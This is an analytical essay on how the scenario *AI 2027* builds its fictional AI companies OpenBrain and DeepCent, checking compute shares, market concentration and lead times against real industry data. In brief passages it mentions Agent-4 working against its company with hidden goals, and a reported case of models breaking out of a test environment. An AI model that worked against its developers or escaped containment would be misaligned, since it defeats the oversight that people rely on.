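| Capabilities researchers | 140 | 70% |
| Security, monitoring and control | 25 | 12.5% |
| Preparedness or similar teams | 15 | 7.5% |
| Alignment | 10 | 5% |
| Executives | 10 | 5% |

OpenBrain's silo has 10 people working on alignment and 14 times as many making the model more capable. Counting monitoring, control and preparedness as safety work raises the number from 10 to 50, or a quarter of the silo. It would be misleading to apply either share to the whole company, because OpenBrain may have more alignment researchers who aren't allowed to know about Agent-2, and another 50 people in the silo are government officials.

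The story might not change if there were 30 alignment researchers instead of 10. Their main difficulty is that nobody can see inside the models well enough to determine the models' goals. When some of the researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, executives and officials decide how to respond. The low number mostly illustrates OpenBrain's priorities. An author who wanted to show that more alignment staff would have prevented the disaster would need to describe something the extra 20 people could have done.

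A last trait shows how an author can invent behaviour without copying any company. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with the UK's AI Security Institute ("AISI" in the text) before deployment. It then defines deployment as external release, so it can use Agent-3 internally for months without telling the institute. This is a guess about how a company under pressure would interpret an inconvenient promise. The text doesn't attribute the behaviour to a real company and isn't evidence that one has done it.

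### The company with the best of everything

An author who builds a composite usually sets its traits one at a time, giving the invented leader a figure similar to or slightly higher than that of the best real company for each trait. Each figure then looks reasonable, but the company as a whole may not resemble any that exists or is likely to exist.

A composite company for late 2026 with ChatGPT's users, Amazon's capital spending and xAI's largest data centre would not match any real company. OpenAI probably has the most weekly users of any AI developer, because of ChatGPT. Amazon probably has the highest capital spending. Fortune reported in July 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, while Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend $195–205 billion. The largest single AI data centre in operation is xAI's Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, according to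 Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity*.

A scenario that puts one invented company ahead on users, spending and data centres is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose there are five companies, each equally likely to lead on each measure. If the measures were unrelated, the chance that one company led on all three would be 5 × (1/5)³, or 4%. They are related, since a company with more users can raise more money for data centres. But even if the company with the most users had a 60% chance of leading on each of the other two measures, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 36% chance of leading on both.

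The combination also affects the plot. Amazon spends much of its money on computing power that it rents to other companies, so its $220 billion doesn't all go into training its own models. A composite with both the money and the users wouldn't have to negotiate with a cloud provider or share its chips with a big customer. It could move faster than any of the real companies, and readers might mistake that speed for a finding about AI when it only results from how the author put the company together.

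The fault is sometimes less serious than it looks, because a company can use things it doesn't own. OpenAI, for example, rents much of its computing power. An author can reasonably give a composite company a huge data centre and no construction budget, as long as the story includes the company that built the data centre.

OpenBrain has the fault to some extent. In late 2025, it is building the biggest data centres ever. It usually has the best public model, it helps lead a 30% rise in the stock market in 2026, and the Department of Defense gives it more and more work. Its computing cluster, a network of sites across the country, already draws 2 gigawatts. That is about twice as much as Colossus 2 in September 2026, but Colossus 2 is a single site.

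*AI 2027* also gives OpenBrain weaknesses. Other companies spend more on data centres, rivals briefly catch up with its public model, and its security is mediocre. It is expected to spend more on computing power in 2026 than it earns. By July 2027, 60% of Americans disapprove of it and 25% approve. These weaknesses make OpenBrain more believable, though most do little to slow it down. Its poor security hurts it mainly by helping DeepCent, and the President protects it from public disapproval.

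### Checking whether the traits fit together

An author can test a composite for this fault with a table and some division.

1. Write down each trait as a number with a date, and say whether the company owns the thing or only uses it.
2. Put the same figures for each real company next to it.
3. For each real company, work out how many times larger or smaller the composite is on each trait, and note the biggest difference.
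4. If every real company differs from the composite by more than a factor of two on at least one trait, either change the composite or explain in the story how it got that way.

The factor of two is arbitrary. An author writing about events three years away would need to allow for growth before applying it. The invented figures below show how the check works.

| Company | Weekly users | Yearly capital spending | Largest data centre | Biggest difference from the composite |
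|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 million | $30 billion | 500 MW | 7.3 times (spending) |
| Q | 200 million | $220 billion | 700 MW | 5 times (users) |
| R | 50 million | $40 billion | 950 MW | 20 times (users) |
| Composite | 1,000 million | $220 billion | 950 MW | – |

The composite fails because even Q, the company most like it, has only a fifth as many users. The simplest fix is to start from one company and change only what the story can account for. If the author starts from P and has an investor double its spending, the invented company has 1 billion users, $60 billion in spending and a 500-megawatt data centre, all within a factor of two of P's figures. The author must then include the investor in the story, and the investor may want something in return.

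A composite built from a single starting company will look more like that company and may only thinly disguise it. One way to avoid this is to build the composite twice, from different starting companies, and see whether the plot changes. If it doesn't, the author can use either version and make the details that identify the company vaguer.

A composite can pass this check and still have figures that are inconsistent with each other, so dividing the figures by one another is a useful second check. *AI 2027* puts the hardware OpenBrain is using in 2026 at $200 billion and 6 gigawatts, or about $33 billion per gigawatt. Its figures for the whole world are $1 trillion and 38 gigawatts, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. OpenBrain's hardware therefore costs around 27% more per gigawatt than the world average, which is believable if OpenBrain has more of the newest chips. Its yearly computing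 costs of $40 billion would cover the price of the hardware in five years, ignoring electricity and other running costs, which also seems reasonable.

The 2025 cluster looks odder, because OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on it and has 2 gigawatts running, or $50 billion per gigawatt. The most likely explanation is that some of the money has gone into unfinished sites, since Kokotajlo and Lifland mention construction that will at least double the cluster through 2026. An author who found a gap like this in a draft could fix it by listing the spending on finished and unfinished sites separately.

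These comparisons only work if the figures measure the same thing. OpenBrain's $200 billion is the cost of all the hardware it is using, built up over several years, while Amazon's $220 billion is what it plans to spend in one year, so the figures don't show that the two companies are about the same size. *AI 2027* labels OpenBrain's figure "capital expenditure", which makes readers more likely to mistake it for annual spending.

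OpenBrain's headcount excludes most of the people it pays. It has about 3,000 staff, but in January 2027 it is also paying for the equivalent of 20,000 full-time workers to record themselves doing long tasks, so that its models can learn from them. At $100 an hour for 2,000 hours a year, this costs $4 billion a year. Using the headcount to estimate how many people depend on OpenBrain for work, or how many might leak something about its training, would give a figure too low by a factor of more than seven.

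The main text and the notes also disagree about how many Chinese spies there are, with "legions" in the story and only "several" in the note on the silo. "Legions" is probably one of Scott Alexander's jokes, so the note is the better guide to whether stronger vetting would have protected Agent-2.

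## Setting the leader's margin and market share

Readers of a story about one AI company may assume that the company dominates its industry, even if the author never wrote that. The attention a story gives a company may have little to do with its compute share or its lead. Compute share is the fraction of the world's AI-relevant computing power that the company controls. Its lead is the number of months a rival would need to match its current capability.

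In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute in August 2027, and all American companies together have 70%. OpenBrain's American rivals therefore have 50%, two and a half times its share, but none of them is named, and they act in only a handful of sentences before the story splits into two endings. DeepCent has just 10% of the world's compute, yet it is named and has a giant data centre at a nuclear power plant.

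One reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that both endings assume only one or two AGI models, although in practice models kept overtaking one another. Kokotajlo replied that AI has strong returns to scale, so small developers would struggle to compete with giant data centres and training runs, and that he expected winner-take-all pressures to intensify once AI speeds up AI research. He added that the team's wargames usually have a leading company and a handful of close followers, much like the real industry at the time. The team therefore forecasts a small number of serious developers, but the scenario follows only one of the American ones for storytelling reasons.

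### What 20% of the world's compute means

In *Compute Forecast*, the scenario's supplement on computing power, Dean (2025) expected the largest two or three developers to each have 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. To show how the rest might be divided, he assumed OpenAI would be the leader.

His forecast can be compared with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world shares below are those estimates divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, a rough figure for all the AI chips in operation at the time from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

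| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of world compute, December 2025 | Dean's forecast share, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 11% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 10% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 7% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 6% | 6% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 | 4% | 12% |
| Chinese AGI developers | – | – | 12% |

OpenAI's share is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how long new chips take to go into operation. If the delay is six months instead of three, the world total falls to about 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to about 15%.

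OpenBrain's 20% share of the world's computing power looks reasonable so far. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. If both kept growing at those rates, OpenAI's share would grow by a third each year, from 11% to about 19% by the end of 2027. The story gives OpenBrain 20% slightly early, by August 2027, when Dean's own table of training runs puts the leader at 16–18%.

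It is less clear that one company will stand out. Dean's runner-up, Google, has four-fifths as much compute as his leader. The real gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind in December 2025 may have been smaller, or Google DeepMind may have been ahead. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which includes all of OpenAI's range except possibly its edges.

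Compute share is a poor guide to who has the best model. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind probably had about a third more compute than Anthropic. But in May 2026 Epoch AI judged that Google DeepMind was behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where an AI works through programming tasks with little supervision. Having the biggest single supercomputer is an even worse guide, because its owner can have less total compute than its rivals. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers 500 systems, lists xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, as the most powerful in March 2025. By the end of that year, xAI probably had the least total compute of the five developers.

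The 20% refers to compute that the leader uses, most of which it rents. Dean expects the leading company to own about 6% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027, while Microsoft, Google and Amazon own 18% each. Measured by the compute it owns, OpenBrain would be a medium-sized company that depends on much larger ones.

### Working out the concentration index

The concentration index, or Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared percentage shares of all the companies in a market. A company with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000, and ten companies with 10% each score 1,000 in total. Squaring gives big companies disproportionate weight.

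*AI 2027* doesn't divide the American rivals' 50 points among companies, so any index for it is an illustration. Suppose the 50 points belong to five equal companies, which is how many American rivals the slowdown ending shuts down. Ignore small holders, including everyone outside the American total and DeepCent. The index is then:

20² + (5 × 10²) + 10² = 400 + 500 + 100 = 1,000

The equal split doesn't distort this much. Dean's uneven shares of 20, 16, 12, 11, 6 and 12 give 1,101.

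The US merger guidelines give thresholds for judging these numbers. Under the current version, from 2023, officials presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100 points. The 2010 version set much looser thresholds of 2,500 and 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The new guidelines also have a test based on the merged company's share, which must be above 30%, with the index again rising by more than 100 points, according to a briefing on JD Supra. JD Supra's *Here to Stay?* reported that the two agencies that enforce the guidelines confirmed in February 2025 that they would keep them, although some lawyers had expected the Trump administration to drop them. The guidelines still shape merger reviews, according to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026).

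OpenBrain's market has a concentration index of 1,000, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, even though the story is almost entirely about OpenBrain.

However, the answer changes if the market is defined more narrowly. Much of the world's compute runs systems like the one that chooses what people see on Instagram, and their operators aren't trying to build AGI. If we count only OpenBrain, its five rivals and DeepCent, their shares total 80 points, and rescaling them to 100% gives an index of 1,563. If we also leave out DeepCent, the index is 1,837, just over the threshold. Dean's six shares, rescaled in the same way, give 1,857.

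The real industry is above the 1,800 threshold on this narrower view too. Epoch AI's estimates for the five American developers give an index of about 2,220. Five companies of equal size would score 2,000, and it would take at least six to get below 1,800, so the figure mostly reflects how many developers are on the list. The list is also incomplete, since Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that it covers only American developers for now and that some Chinese ones also belong at the frontier.

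The right market for measuring the leader's share depends on the question. A market narrower than world compute is probably better for judging who could train the next dangerous model, because a company using a million chips to run adverts isn't competing to train one. If the question is what a government could do in an emergency, world compute makes more sense, because the government could take those chips and put them to another use.

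### Handing the rivals' compute to OpenBrain

In August 2027, the White House draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

The government carries out the plan in the slowdown ending. In the notes to *AI 2027*, the rivals' leaders accept it without suing, and they take token payments for the compute instead of holding out for enormous sums. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. Only 50 of the 70 American points are easy to combine. The other 20 are in small clusters, busy with critical work, or too hard to gather and secure.

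To continue the illustration, OpenBrain's gain of 30 points is as much compute as three of its five equal rivals had. If the other two survive, the index is:

50² + (2 × 10²) + 10² = 2,500 + 200 + 100 = 2,800

In the table, two surviving companies hold the remaining 20 points, but the notes describe those points as scattered. Leaving them out as small holdings would give 2,600.

| What counts as the market | Index before the transfer | Index after the transfer |
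|---|---|---|
| All the world's AI compute | 1,000 | 2,800 |
| Frontier developers, including DeepCent | 1,563 | 4,375 |
| American frontier developers only | 1,837 | 5,510 |

Measured by world compute, the story's market becomes highly concentrated only when the state transfers compute to OpenBrain. The concentration index rises by 1,800 points, 18 times the increase that would count against an ordinary merger, and OpenBrain's share reaches 50%, well above the 30% threshold. The narrower markets were already near the threshold for high concentration or just over it, but the transfer still raises concentration far more than the race had.

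The guidelines wouldn't settle whether such a transfer was legal, because they describe how officials review mergers, usually from shares of sales, and companies can argue against the presumption. The harder legal question is whether the DPA would allow it. Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede in a note that if the rivals' chief executives resisted, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, argues that the DPA has a limited scope and that President Biden's order on AI, which used the law mainly to make companies report on their models, had already exceeded it. If that order went too far, taking a company's data centres for a competitor's benefit would presumably go much further, which may be why the story needs the chief executives to cooperate.

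Companies can also transfer compute without government involvement. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Moving Colossus 1 from xAI to Anthropic in the December 2025 figures raises the index for the five American developers by about 140 points. An increase of that size would be significant in a merger, but a rental is easier to undo and xAI is building more capacity. OpenBrain's 30 percentage points in August 2027 would be some 60 to 80 times as much compute as Colossus 1, based on Dean's estimates of the world total.

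Ordinary growth would take much longer to produce a company with half the world's compute. At the rates used above, OpenAI would get there in about 2031. Even that is probably too early, because a company's compute can grow faster than the world's only while there are other users to outbid for chips. Epoch estimates that once the top developers have taken most of the spare compute, quadrupling their own every year would require more than doubling the whole industry's capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

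A government that wanted more control could also avoid giving the compute to a private company. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both companies into public agencies and running their product development somewhat like the national laboratories. An author who wants a single American project could write that version, but would have to replace OpenBrain's chief executive with a public official and probably change much of the plot.

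### How a short lead grows

OpenBrain extends its lead over its rivals without getting a larger share of the chips. In February 2027, according to a note, it has twice DeepCent's compute, and the other American companies together have five times DeepCent's. The proportions are the same in August, when OpenBrain has 20%, the other American companies 50% and DeepCent 10%. Over roughly the same period, OpenBrain's AI R&D progress multiplier rises from 3 to 25.

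A multiplier can open a large gap in a few months. If OpenBrain spends three months at a multiplier of 10, it makes as much algorithmic progress as it would in 30 months without AI help. A rival that starts level with OpenBrain but makes no progress in that time ends up 30 months of unaided progress behind. The rival's own multiplier then determines how long it takes to reach the level OpenBrain had at the end of the three months.

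| The rival's situation | Time to cover the 30 months of progress |
|---|---|
| Multiplier of 1 (no AI help) | 30 months |
| Multiplier of 4 | 7.5 months |
| Multiplier of 10 | 3 months |
| Multiplier of 10, and a third of OpenBrain's ideas leak | 2 months |

OpenBrain's lead grows only if its rival covers the same ground more slowly than OpenBrain did. A rival with equally good AI tools stays three months behind, and one that also picks up OpenBrain's ideas narrows the gap. The argument for a growing lead therefore depends on rivals speeding up less than OpenBrain and on OpenBrain's ideas staying inside the company.

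The first condition is more plausible if the leader keeps its best model to itself, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2. If it sells the model, rivals can use it for their own research. But the rivals in the story have their own models, and by July 2027 their public releases are approaching the automated coder OpenBrain had in January. Those models should also speed up the rivals' research.

The second condition, that OpenBrain's ideas don't reach its rivals, is weaker. In the story, OpenBrain's staff go to parties and live with people from other AI companies, and many of its algorithmic secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. A critic of the single-leader assumption expects researchers who change jobs to keep spreading ideas, because non-disclosure agreements only partly prevent this. The critic accepts that Kokotajlo and his co-authors have considered this and expect the gaps to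 widen anyway. By August in the story, the government is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees, which would make leaks less likely, but the ideas could have spread in the months before then.

The gap between two companies can widen even when the lead in months stays the same. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in both August and October 2027. Suppose OpenBrain's multiplier is 10 in June and July, 25 in August and 50 in September. (The story gives no separate figure for July.) At the start of August, DeepCent's two-month lag equals 10 + 10 = 20 months of unaided algorithmic progress. At the start of October, it equals 25 + 50 = 75 months. A two-month lead might therefore be enough to win a cyberwar in October, even though it was not enough in August.

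These figures overstate the gap because they cover only algorithms. A multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about 5.5 times faster, so three months equal about 16 months of ordinary progress, not 30. The gap also stops growing if the leader's algorithms reach a hard limit, which would give even a slow rival time to catch up.

### Whether real leads last this long

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score for each model, is a useful check on OpenBrain's three-to-nine-month lead. GPT-4 held the top place for about a year. But The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the leader changed 17 times by June 2026. The median time at the top was about seven weeks. Only OpenAI's o1, which led for just over three months, reached the low end of OpenBrain's range in that period.

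The 17 changes are between models, sometimes from the same company, so not every change means that a rival caught up. Globaia, which makes data visualisations, counts 12 changes between companies in Epoch's data since GPT-4 came out. After GPT-4's long stay at the top, the lead passed from one company to another every two to three months on average. This rough count from a secondary source suggests that the typical company's time at the top was a little shorter than OpenBrain's minimum lead.

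Even this doesn't directly measure how far behind the others were. A better test would count the months between one company reaching its best score and another matching or beating it. On Epoch's index, the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a lead of three to nine months should mean a gap of roughly 4 to 11 points between the top company and the next one. An author could check this whenever a new model comes out.

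The main objection to all these figures is that they come from public releases. *AI 2027* anticipates this, noting that companies often wait a few months between getting a result and releasing a model. It gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released R1 about a month after OpenAI released o1. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think the true gap was wider, because OpenAI probably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before o1 came out.

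There is also some direct evidence that companies hold back better models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased research system, had broken out of a test environment. Anyone comparing public models that month would have underestimated OpenAI. They might have underestimated its rivals too, since the forecasting company FutureSearch describes those rivals as also holding back stronger internal models.

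Secrecy hides a lead only when the leader waits longer than its rivals. If every company waits the same length of time, the public lead equals the internal one. Otherwise:

internal lead = public lead + the leader's delay − the rival's delay

Suppose a rival's public model matches the leader's two months later. If the leader held its model back for four months and the rival held its own back for one, the internal lead is 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 months, well within OpenBrain's range. If both waited four months, the internal lead is two months. If the leader waited one month and the rival waited four, the formula gives −1, so the supposed leader was a month behind.

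The same reasoning applies to the story's own figures. In July 2027, the rivals' public models approach what OpenBrain had internally in January, a gap of six months or slightly more. Because this compares public models with an internal one, the gap includes any time the rivals waited before release. If they waited two months, they were about four months behind.

The 17 changes make a nine-month lead hard to justify from the public record alone. They don't refute the scenario, especially since OpenBrain's lead is supposed to grow mostly after it stops releasing its best models. An author who wants a lead that long should include a reason for it, such as a long period of secrecy by the leader that its rivals can't afford to copy because they need the revenue.

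There is better evidence for a small group of leaders than for a single one. Developers need more and more money to compete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of the leading systems doubled every year, and OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. This supports Kokotajlo's point about returns to scale. But Epoch AI found that two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were likely to benefit, and that Anthropic was catching up, so a market can become more concentrated even as its leader becomes easier to overtake. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion.

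For a story set in the next year or two, a reasonable starting point is a public lead of about two months, plus whatever the author thinks the leader gains by secrecy. The author can then try the plot again with a one-month lead. In October 2027, OpenBrain's managers hesitate to stop using Agent-4 because DeepCent is two months behind. If an American company were only one month behind, they would worry about that company too, and beating China would no longer be enough to justify continuing to use Agent-4.

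## Representing China's developers by one company

When DeepCent first appears in *AI 2027*, it is one of a few strong Chinese developers. A year later it does nearly all of China's frontier AI work, because the state has merged the others into it. OpenBrain stands for whichever American company is ahead, while DeepCent also reflects a forecast that the Chinese government will merge the country's AI developers.

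The name seems to combine DeepSeek and Tencent. In the first part of the story, using it lets Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid choosing between those two and Alibaba, the third company on their list of strong Chinese projects. After the merger, the choice no longer matters, because all three would presumably belong to the same organisation.

### How the state builds DeepCent

By mid-2026 in the story, China has about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. Kokotajlo and Lifland put China's total at 3 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as a year earlier. Of the 1.5 million added, they expect 800,000 to come from Huawei's chips, 450,000 from smuggling and 250,000 from legal imports.

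China's General Secretary has always preferred factories to software companies, but hawks in his party persuade him to nationalise AI research. At first the companies share only ideas while they finish their own work. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing up tasks, so that one data centre might train a new model while another runs experiments. Over about a year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent. They will eventually live and work at the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a guarded site beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

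| Date in the story | China's compute (million H100-equivalents) | Share in the CDZ | Share working for DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 3 | Zone just created | Almost 50% |
| February 2027 | 5 | 40% | Not given |
| August 2027 | 8.3 | 60% | 75% |

(The totals for 2027 follow from the size of the zone and its share.)

In mid-2026, half of China's compute remains outside the collective. It runs services such as social-media recommendations or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful. More than 80% of new chips go to the zone, rising to over 90% by the end of the year. The rest go to companies that had already ordered them.

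The zone's 40% share of China's compute in February 2027 seems to come from giving it 80% of the new compute. China's compute has doubled in about a year, so half of it is new, and 80% of half is 40%. This is slightly high, because the 80% rule only began in mid-2026. About 2 million of the 5 million H100-equivalents arrived after that, and even if 90% of them went to the zone, the zone would have 36% of the national total.

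The main text and the notes differ on how complete the merger is by August 2027. In the main text, almost all of China's compute is working for DeepCent, while in the notes 60% is in the zone and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere. China has 10% of the world's compute by then, so 75% of China's compute would give DeepCent 7.5% of the world total, not the 10% that the story compares with OpenBrain's 20%.

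### What the merger adds

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. In reply, AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argued that a country's total compute matters less than how much of it one project can use. The team estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, but that DeepSeek had barely 1%. For 2027 they gave a single Chinese project 10 of China's 15 percentage points. (The scenario's own figures for China are a little lower.)

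The table shows how much depends on this, using the story's shares for August 2027.

| Compute available to China's leading project | Share of world compute | OpenBrain has |
|---|---|---|
| All of China's | 10% | 2 times as much |
| 75%, as in the notes | 7.5% | 2.7 times as much |
| Half, as in mid-2026 | 5% | 4 times as much |
| One-sixth of that half, if six equal companies split it | 0.8% | 24 times as much |

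An author could replace OpenAI with Google and still have an American leader with something like 15–20% of the world's compute in 2027. But neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is anything like DeepCent, and only the state can create such a company, by taking chips and researchers from the other Chinese developers.

AI Futures Project describes rapid centralisation in China, with hardly any in America, as a conservative assumption, meaning that it makes America's lead look smaller than it otherwise would. The merger therefore strengthens China's position in the scenario, and the plot depends on it. Compute limits research so tightly by October 2027 that a Chinese company with 1% of the world's compute could hardly stay two months behind OpenBrain. Without the merger, the OpenBrain executives who want to keep using Agent-4 would lose their best argument, which is that China is only two months behind.

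### China's developers in late 2026

The scenario's figures for China's total compute were fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. The scenario's total rises from 1.5 million in mid-2025 to 3 million a year later, so it would pass 2 million at about the same time. Epoch AI also estimates that about 10% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 ended up in China, close to the scenario's 12%.

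Several Chinese companies are still competing to develop AI models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By mid-September it had fallen to ninth, behind newer American models. DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max in July, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Tencent and MiniMax also develop models. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* compares three newer entrants to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash. The entrants are apparently the game studio miHoYo, the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan.

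No merger of these companies had become public by mid-November 2026. Haiqing Yu, who studies Chinese technology policy, describes the industry better than DeepCent does. In *China's Approach to AI*, Yu (2026) calls it "managed pluralism", in which the state plans the energy, data centres, chips and training of researchers, and companies compete on that foundation. Provinces and cities also compete for talent and investment. Developers remain rivals even when they are close together, as Moonshot and Z.ai are in Beijing. DIGITIMES's *Beijing's AI 'golden circle' draws Moonshot, Z.ai, US$14B in funding* (2026) describes talent, capital and policy support gathering around Beijing while competition intensifies.

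DeepSeek and Tencent have moved closer together through commercial investment. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing in October 2026. Such an investment may give Tencent some influence over DeepSeek, but it doesn't give DeepSeek access to Alibaba's chips or Moonshot's researchers.

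China has set up a state-owned company, China National Data Group, to combine data from different regions and industries, according to The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*. This is much weaker centralisation than the scenario's. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Chinese companies have little incentive to exchange data with each other. They would probably be even less willing to hand over model weights voluntarily.

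Most of the leading developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, instead release open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and run. People have predicted since January 2025 that Beijing would stop this, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, found in August that the releases had continued and that the government hadn't decided how to balance openness against control. Open weights let Chinese companies learn from each other without a merger, though American companies can learn from them too. In the story, by contrast, DeepCent works in a sealed zone.

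Beijing has since moved towards more control. On 16 October it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export-control list and required exporters to register them immediately (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The draft would cover models that use at least 10²⁶ computing operations, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank among the world's top ten (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). Within a week, a state-media account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the procedures for open-sourcing their models abroad (The Business Times, *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*, 2026). But Alibaba released its newest Qwen flagship without weights (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, November).

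China's best models may therefore become secret, as they do in the story, while the companies stay separate. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* imagines three ways Beijing might handle a Chinese model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos, none of which requires a merger: letting the company release it, giving it first to ministries and trusted firms, or keeping it only within the labs and ministries.

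A defender of the scenario could reply that only the date is wrong. The story's merger isn't complete until mid-2027, and its General Secretary acts because he becomes convinced that AGI is near. There is some evidence that Beijing takes AGI seriously. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Party sees frontier research and everyday uses of AI as supporting each other, and that the state already builds computing centres and funds research. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese developers mostly compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. It mentions the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba, both on Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of companies, as exceptions who talk about AGI.

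This defence works for the final merger but not for its first stages. Under the scenario, more than 80% of China's new AI chips should by now be going to one site. Companies could share ideas in secret, but a site that size would be hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which may not be China's largest, has only 7% of the computing capacity of xAI's Colossus 2. A later merger is still possible. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats full state control as an open question in both countries, with the answer depending on how dangerous each government thinks AI has become.

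The separate companies have also done better than the compute argument suggests. Kimi K3 reached third place without a national project behind it. Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, may partly explain this. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling advanced American models on a large scale. Distillation could help a small company follow the leaders closely, but probably wouldn't be enough to overtake them. Rank also doesn't measure how many months separate the models, and Qian notes that China is still consistently months behind on general benchmarks.

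### Whether DeepCent exists to justify the race

The critic who took OpenBrain for OpenAI also objects to DeepCent, arguing that the Chinese company is a foil, described in much less detail than OpenBrain and used mainly to make racing look necessary. The critic adds that only an American AI has a chance of being aligned in the story, so making AI safe and making sure America wins become the same goal.

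The linguist Emily Bender makes a related criticism in *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, a post for Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. She mainly criticizes OpenAI's reports on covert operations linked to China, which she thinks help the company argue that regulation would hold America back. This reminds her of *AI 2027*, whose protagonists are working against a fictitious Chinese company. She makes the comparison in one sentence and doesn't show that the scenario has the same purpose.

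Both critics worry about how people in power will read the story. JD Vance, the US Vice President, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too and Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI controlled by China.

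The critic sees this as proof that the story failed to make a pause look like a serious option. Another reader was encouraged that a vice president hadn't dismissed the idea. Vance's answer fits both interpretations. American officials had worried about competition with China for years before *AI 2027*, so the interview is better evidence that the story failed to remove this worry than that it created it.

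The plot makes racing look dangerous, and China's government twice supports alternatives, which would be odd if DeepCent existed only to make the race look necessary. In the race ending, the executives who want to keep using Agent-4 get their way, and everyone dies. In August 2027, China asks for an arms control treaty, mainly because it is afraid of losing, and American diplomats refuse. In October, it joins Europe, India, Israel and Russia in calling for a pause.

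*AI 2027* also states that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation", and Kokotajlo and his co-authors prefer the decision to slow down over the decision to race. This answers the charge that they wanted a race, but a story can still encourage one by accident.

The critics could find stronger evidence outside the story, in AI Futures Project's post *Why America Wins*. AI Futures Project says there that it would be happiest if both countries stopped racing and agreed on an international framework. But it also tells people who care about the arms race that nothing matters more than enforcing chip sanctions, and that a few hundred million dollars would be enough to "decisively win the AI race". A reader who took the post as encouragement to beat China would not be misreading it badly.

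The *AI 2027* team's later recommendations leave less room for representing China's developers by one company. In July 2026 the team proposed a deal between all the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence arrives in 2040 after about a decade of cautious work, as *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains.

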